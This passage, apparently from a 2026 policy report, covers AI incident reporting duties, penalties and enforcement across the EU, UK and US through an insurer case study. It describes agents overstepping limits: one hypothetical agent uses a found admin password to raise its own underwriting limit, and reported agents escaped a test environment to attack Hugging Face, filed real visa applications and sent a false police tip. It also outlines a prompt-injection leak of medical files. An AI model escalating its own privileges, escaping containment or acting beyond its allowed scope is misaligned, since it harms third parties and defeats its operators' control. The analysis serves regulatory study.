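Reporting too quickly is also risky, because early accounts "tend to harden into the record", as A&O Shearman warn. They add that firms now investigate with AI tools whose errors can end up in reports to regulators. It would be safer for Dublin to write that it has found one affected message so far than to write that the agent sent only one. The GDPR allows a controller to supply information in stages, so an incomplete first report does not in itself violate it.

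**Hours 72 to 82.** By Friday the search has found the records of 340 people: 180 in the UK, 130 in Germany and 30 in New York. Dublin has until hour 75 to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for the group's EU business. London notifies the UK regulator about the applicants in the UK, and its 72 hours may have started later than Dublin's if it learned later that their files were involved. Dublin's second report to the Central Bank is due 72 hours after the first, by hour 82.

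The New York company has 72 hours to report to the Department of Financial Services, counted from when it determines that an incident has happened. The incident is reportable to the department because state law requires the company to notify the attorney general when residents' medical information leaks. The company must also tell the residents within 30 days of discovering the leak. The Dublin and London companies have no fixed number of days for telling applicants, but leaked diagnoses will usually put them at high risk, so the companies shouldn't wait for the investigation to end.

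The group has now reported to at least seven authorities in three countries. If it is listed in the US, it must also consider whether the leak is material to investors. A leak of 340 files is probably not material for a €5 billion group, unless news of it causes the group to lose customers.

The group's suppliers may have reported nothing. The cloud company's servers kept working, so it has no service disruption to report. Nobody has to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the group built the agent for itself and the laboratory's hosted model is probably not a product. If the group had bought the agent as installed software, the maker would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploit. Penningtons Manches Cooper add that the maker must also inform affected users, and that the national response team may inform them if the maker is slow. An insurer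 that buys software can therefore expect its supplier to tell it about a flaw, but an insurer that builds on a hosted model can't.

The laboratory's reporting duties are less clear. If it handles applicants' files on London's behalf, it must tell London about any breach it discovers, but it may argue that the model behaved as documented and that the leak happened in the agent. Under Article 55, its duty to report depends on whether the leak was a serious incident. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak caused by inadequate security might qualify, and the code would then give the laboratory 15 days to report it. But the laboratory may not learn of the leak unless the insurer tells it. The American frontier laws do not require it to report the leak, because nobody has died and no catastrophe appears imminent.

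If the same incident happened in 2028, London would also have to consider Article 73, as the provider of a high-risk system, and face the same question about fundamental rights.

### An agent that oversteps and does no harm

In a different version of the case, nobody attacks the agent. It is allowed to issue British policies of up to £500,000 and must refer anything larger to an underwriter. It finds an old administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to raise its own limit, and issues a policy for £800,000. An underwriter notices the next morning. The customer is insurable and keeps the policy.

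Almost none of the duties in the table now require a report. No personal data leaked, although if the agent had opened files it had no permission to read, this could count as unauthorised access. No service failed, no malicious actor exploited a product, and nobody was hurt. The result would be much the same if the agent had been working for the company in Dublin or New York. DORA requires a financial company to record its technology incidents but to report only major ones, and this one is nowhere near major. New York's definition of a cyber security *event* includes an attempt to misuse an information system, but the company has to report only the more serious *incidents*.

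The duty most likely to still apply is the FCA's Principle 11, which requires a firm to tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear. TLT, a law firm, expects near misses to remain covered by that principle after the new rules start. An agent that promotes itself seems a good candidate for reporting under it, but the insurer has to decide.

The American agencies' voluntary guidance of October 2026 fits this case much better. National Law Review explains that the system is the target in an ordinary cyber security incident, while in a "control incident" the AI system is the source. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The self-promoting agent caused a control incident, which the binding laws don't cover. The binding laws do cover the leak of 340 medical files, but it wasn't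 a control incident because the agent was following an attacker's instruction, which the guidance counts as an instruction.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real example from the same month. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the actual form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods of testing. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode.

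The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. But the task force's statement is not a statute, and at the end of November *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still said that companies decide how, when and what to report.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, notes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days. It also notes that a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police by one of Anthropic's models went undetected for 72 days. The vendor sells products for this kind of problem, but the dates come from the laboratories' own disclosures. As the second delay shows, a reporting deadline does little if nobody has noticed the incident.

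### Would the UK require reports of near misses?

Commentators disagree about whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already requires companies to report near misses. Pinsent Masons reads its wording on events "capable of having" an adverse effect as including them, while Miller thinks reporting them would be voluntary. They may have different events in mind. The government clearly wants to hear about an attacker who is inside a hospital's network but hasn't yet disrupted anything. If an AI agent tries to fetch a secret and is blocked, however, a significant impact is no longer likely, so under the government's own description of what triggers the duty, the company could choose not to report it. Miller's reading is more likely to be right for that kind of near miss.

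The separate clause on AI agents applies only after an incident, so it doesn't cover near misses. The Cabinet Office promised in October to look at these, but left the details to be worked out with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report them. Narayan told MPs the same day that the government was also planning its own response for when agents cause serious harm.

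Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that reporting was "still only under consideration" and might bind only the operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not the AI companies. That would be a serious weakness, because a water company can report that its agent tried to change the pump settings, but only the developer could see that the same model had tried something similar at 40 other companies.

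Near-miss reports are useful because they can warn a regulator before any damage is done, but it is hard to decide what should count as a near miss. A well-configured system may refuse thousands of an agent's requests in a day, most of them harmless, and a regulator that received them all would learn little. A company that must report whatever it finds also has a reason to look less hard. A narrower trigger might avoid both problems. For example, companies could report only cases where an agent got past at least one control before another stopped it. NIS2 takes a cautious approach, defining near misses but leaving reporting voluntary.

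Even the Bill's ordinary reporting duties will not apply for some time. Penningtons Manches Cooper expect Royal Assent by spring 2027, and the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists incident reporting among the measures that need secondary legislation before they start. The Bill doesn't cover the insurer, but it would require data centres and providers of digital and managed services to notify customers who have probably been affected by an incident. If the insurer were one of those customers, the cloud company would have to tell it, rather than leaving it to find out for itself.

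### One report instead of several

The European Commission has proposed a single entry point through which companies would report incidents under the GDPR, DORA and NIS2. Linklaters quotes the Commission's slogan, "report once, share many". The proposal would also relax the GDPR's reporting rules. A controller would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

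The single entry point is not yet available. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, at the same time as the amendments to the AI Act but in a separate proposal. The amendments became law in July 2026, but the proposal for the entry point still appears to be before the Parliament and the Council as of early December.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already provides for manufacturers to report through a Single Reporting Platform, so one notice reaches both the national response team and ENISA, as Mondaq notes. In Britain, firms will make one submission through the FCA's online system, whichever of the financial regulators is involved, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*.

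The EU portal would save Dublin one of two forms for the December leak. London and New York would still report separately, and the three regimes that Linklaters list don't include the laboratory's duties under the AI Act. The portal also wouldn't change the definitions or deadlines. Dublin would have to send its DORA notice at hour 10 and could add the data protection details later, so it would still need someone who knows which facts each regulator requires and when. The main gain may be consistency, because two regulators reading the same file are less likely to receive different accounts of the leak.

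## Penalties, enforcement and whether compulsion improves security

If Dublin had reported its leak of medical files late, Ireland's Data Protection Commission could have fined it up to €100 million. The law sets maximums this large as a percentage of the whole group's turnover, and regulators seldom impose fines close to them.

### The maximum penalties

Where a law sets both a fixed sum and a percentage of yearly worldwide turnover, the maximum penalty is normally the higher of the two. For a group with a turnover of €5 billion, the percentage is always higher.

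| Rules | Maximum | For the insurer's group |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99: duties on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €150 million, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 99: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €50 million |
| AI Act, Article 101: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | None. The laboratory could pay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5% | €125 million, if the group sells a product such as a phone app |
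| EU GDPR | €10 million or 2% for the security and reporting duties, €20 million or 4% for breaching the Regulation's basic principles | €100 million or €200 million |
| UK GDPR | £8.7 million or 2%, and £17.5 million or 4% | The same percentages |
| UK NIS Regulations | £17 million | None. The cloud company could pay |
| UK Bill, as introduced | £17 million or 4%, rising to 10% for defying a national security direction | None. The cloud company and perhaps the software firm could pay |
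| DORA | Each country decides. In Ireland, €10 million or 10% | Depends on the Dublin company's own turnover |
| UK financial rules | No fixed limit | Whatever the regulators can justify |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None. The laboratory could pay |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None. The laboratory could pay |
| Contracts | Damages, usually up to an agreed limit | Whatever the group agreed to |

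A small subsidiary can face a fine based on the whole group's turnover. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for the GDPR in 2025, in a case about a Danish furniture chain. The AI Act also refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", so courts will probably read it the same way.

The amounts in the last column shouldn't simply be added up. Under the AI Act, an authority must take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. But the British and Irish data protection regulators act separately, and each could fine the group for its part in the December leak.

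Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, but the article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027. A manufacturer that fails to report before then risks a fine only if national law provides for one.

Fines for poor security are usually much smaller than the maximum. After attackers stole the details of about 400,000 British Airways customers in 2018, the UK regulator proposed a fine of £183 million, or 1.5% of turnover. It eventually fined the airline £20 million, about 0.16% of turnover. The same share of the insurer's turnover would be roughly €8 million.

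Contract remedies often have the lowest limits. Many technology suppliers cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the insurer pays the laboratory €2 million a year under such a contract, it can recover at most €2 million for a leak that costs it €20 million. The laboratory may worry more about the customer's right to cancel the contract, at least if the customer is large.

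### Prison terms in Italy

Italy has gone further and made some failures to secure AI a crime. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) explains the new Article 437-bis of the criminal code, in force since 30 September 2026. The offence covers only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and only conduct that endangers life or safety. A company that leaves out the safeguards on a system that controls traffic lights can commit it by creating the danger of a crash, even if nobody is hurt.

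The sentence depends on what the person did:

- Anyone who leaves out the necessary security or human oversight measures when designing, training, producing or selling the system faces one to five years in prison. Gross negligence is enough, although the sentence is then lower.
- Anyone who tampers with the system faces two to six years.
- A professional user commits an offence only by intentionally leaving out human oversight.

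Sentences are higher if the conduct endangers the security of the state. The company can also be fined 600 to 1,000 "quotas", according to Mondaq. A quota is worth €258 to €1,549 under Italian law, so the fine would be roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. That is small compared with the AI Act's maximum fine, but a prison sentence falls on the manager personally.

It is unclear whether anyone can commit the offence yet. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems until December 2027, so a defence lawyer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. Even after that date, the offence is unlikely to apply to the life underwriting agent, because recording a smoker as a non-smoker doesn't put anyone's life in danger.

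According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, the same decree also lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, helped by a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the damage. If the insurance group sold liability cover to an Italian hospital, it could have to pay for damage caused by the hospital's badly secured AI.

### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under the AI Act for poor security. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, and the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that, in one set of requests, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and how they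 monitor models after release. It sent another set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers, and it can evaluate the company's model if the answers are insufficient. These requests begin an investigation and don't imply that either company broke the law.

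Regulators have a longer record under older laws, though few of the cases involved AI:

- In November 2024, New York officials obtained $9.75 million from the motor insurer GEICO after attackers used its online quotation tools to collect drivers' licence numbers.
- In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not notifying it of a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.
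- In March 2025, the UK regulator fined a health service software supplier, Advanced, £3.07 million. It was the regulator's first fine on a processor.
- In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold American agencies products with known security weaknesses.

The GEICO case is more relevant to the insurer than any case against an AI developer. A quotation tool that gives strangers other people's details has much the same fault as a chatbot that does so, and a regulator can act on that fault without an AI law. The fine on Advanced shows that the software firm itself could be fined, not only its customers.

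Supervisors also check companies before anything goes wrong. DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) reports that Italy's insurance supervisor wants a board-approved assessment of each insurer's cyber and AI resilience by 31 December 2026. Directors who approve one will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the risk. Italy's cyber security agency, now the main enforcer of the AI Act there, can inspect companies without notice.

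### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems during security tests. Neither developer planned these intrusions.

These incidents are a useful test of the law because they did real damage to outsiders and involved two of the companies lawmakers had most in mind, yet the duties that applied were surprisingly limited.

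Under the AI Act, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models and report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the July attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. Unreleased models are a likely weak point, because the Act is much clearer about models on the market than about models still in the laboratory. The July agents ran partly on a released model and partly on a prototype. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before the public heard about the incidents. The Commission's power to fine them began about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

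Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the public did not learn whose agents were responsible until five days later. California's frontier law had been in force for more than six months, but Mission Local reports that the attack fell below its reporting threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how a late change by the legislature limited reports of intrusions to cases of injury or death. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident shows the need for better requirements to share information.

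Criminal law didn't fit well either, because hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access. The clearest security duties fell on Hugging Face, which had to protect its own systems and any personal data in them. Most of the rules in force require a company to keep attackers out of its systems, and include much less on containing the company's own AI agents.

American authorities therefore turned to consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. In October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the demands cover incidents, safeguards and marketing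 materials, which suggests the agency is comparing what the companies promised with what they did. The commission had not announced a case by early December.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press'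 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

The state brought two claims, one under its unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. It did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, although that law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and the state is asking for only $2,500. The choice makes some sense because a judge can order a company to stop a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for a payment. The smaller penalties can also add up, because courts may count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation.

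### The case for compulsion

The usual argument for binding rules has three premises. Buyers can't judge how secure a product is, so suppliers provide too little security. Only companies that already care about security follow voluntary codes. Penalties make the other companies change their practices.

There is good evidence that buyers lack information. In 2019, researchers read the manuals and support pages of 270 connected consumer devices and found little about their security features, so even a careful shopper couldn't have compared the devices on security. An insurer can ask harder questions than a shopper can, but it can't inspect an AI laboratory's servers.

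In the World Economic Forum's surveys, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Article 15 didn't apply in either year. Some of these processes may be superficial, but the rise suggests that demand for AI security can grow without a specific legal duty.

Some companies also lack proper access controls for AI, which they can fix without knowing how a laboratory guards its model weights. In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked such controls. However, IBM sells security services, and organisations that have just had a breach aren't typical.

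The July attack supports a stronger version of the premise. Hugging Face was not buying the model that attacked it, and even perfectly informed customers would have had little reason to pay OpenAI extra to protect another company from OpenAI's tests. This supports binding security duties for developers of dangerous models, but the argument is weaker for an insurer whose failures mostly hurt itself and its customers.

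### What happened to the consumer device code

The best British test of voluntary codes is the code for connected consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The government published it in October 2018 with 13 guidelines, and ETSI later turned it into a European standard, as it has also done with the government's AI code.

One guideline in the voluntary code was that manufacturers should give the public a way to report vulnerabilities, which is cheap to do and easy to check from outside. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than 10% of manufacturers did this in 2018 and about 27% did in 2022. Compliance therefore improved while the code was voluntary, but nearly three-quarters of manufacturers still did not follow one of its easiest guidelines.

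A law that Parliament passed in 2022 made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory when it came into force on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

The precedent is good evidence that most companies don't follow voluntary codes, but weaker evidence that the law worked. A count in the law's first year still found that most manufacturers offered no way to report vulnerabilities, though the sample was worldwide and included companies that don't sell in Britain. The regulator doesn't seem to have published a fine under the law, so the threat of one is untested.

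A public promise also puts more pressure on AI developers than on camera makers, because only a few companies train the largest models, and journalists and governments watch them closely. Even so, only some signatories of the Seoul commitments published safety frameworks on time, which is roughly what we would expect from the premise.

OpenAI was already bound by Article 55 and had signed the EU's code of practice when the July attack happened. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) treats the attack as proof of the limits of voluntary risk management, but the attack is equally good evidence that a binding duty can fail to prevent an incident when nobody can yet enforce it.

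### Do penalties change what companies do?

Spending on security has risen in Europe as the rules have tightened. ENISA surveyed 1,350 organisations in 2024 and found that they spent 9.0% of their technology budgets on information security, up from 7.1% the year before. Many were preparing for NIS2, so regulation may explain part of the increase. But ransomware and the war in Ukraine also gave companies reasons to spend more, and the survey had no comparison group to separate these causes. It also didn't measure how many attacks failed.

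US state laws on notifying people of data breaches provide a better test because states adopted them in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared the states over time and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest and came from a duty to disclose rather than a required level of security.

The evidence therefore provides some support for compulsion, but little basis for judging whether larger maximum fines would help. OpenAI published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards after July, though no regulator had fined it. Publicity, frightened customers and the prospect of a lawsuit may have been enough, but they would put much less pressure on a little-known supplier.

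### Outdated rules, paperwork and small firms

Security rules can stay in force after experts have abandoned the advice behind them. In 2017, NIST recommended that organisations stop forcing people to change their passwords at regular intervals, because people respond by choosing weaker ones. The payment card industry's security standard still required a change every 90 days for years afterwards. A list of approved defences against prompt injection could become outdated faster than the password rule did.

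Disclosure laws partly address this problem. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when acting early risks locking in bad policies and acting late risks serious harm. The July attack exposed a weakness in this approach. It was the year's most important incident, yet the law didn't require anyone to report it.

Compliance can also take time from security work. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, has reported that some members' heads of security spend 30 to 50% of their time on compliance. The Institute lobbies for lighter regulation, so the figure may be high. But the insurer's seven incident reports in three days show how reporting could take time from security work, because the people who write such reports are often those who understand the attack best.

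A related objection is that new rules may not address the cause of the last failure. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* points out that the proposals after the July attack called for audits, testing standards and outside evaluators, while the cause was a badly isolated test with the safety systems switched off. Audits could still help, because a competent auditor might well ask how a laboratory isolates its tests, but an auditor who only checks that a policy exists would miss the problem.

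Lawmakers could limit these drawbacks by following the consumer device law and requiring a few measures that outsiders can check and that are unlikely to become outdated. For AI, these might include a public way to report vulnerabilities, notice to customers before a model changes, a limit on what an agent can do without approval, and prompt reports when an agent enters someone else's system. Stronger duties make more sense for the few developers whose mistakes can hurt people who never dealt with them.

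Small firms would still bear more of the burden. In ENISA's 2024 survey, 34% of small and medium-sized companies said they couldn't ask for the extra budget to comply with new cyber security rules. To help, the AI Act limits a smaller company's fine to the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. If the software firm has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine for breaching Article 15 is €180,000 instead of €15 million.

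With that relief, the firm might save money by paying the fine instead of complying, since the Commission's 2021 study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 or more. The real cost should be lower, because the Act lets providers scale the system to their size. An order to withdraw its product is also a greater threat to the firm than the fine, since it could end the business.
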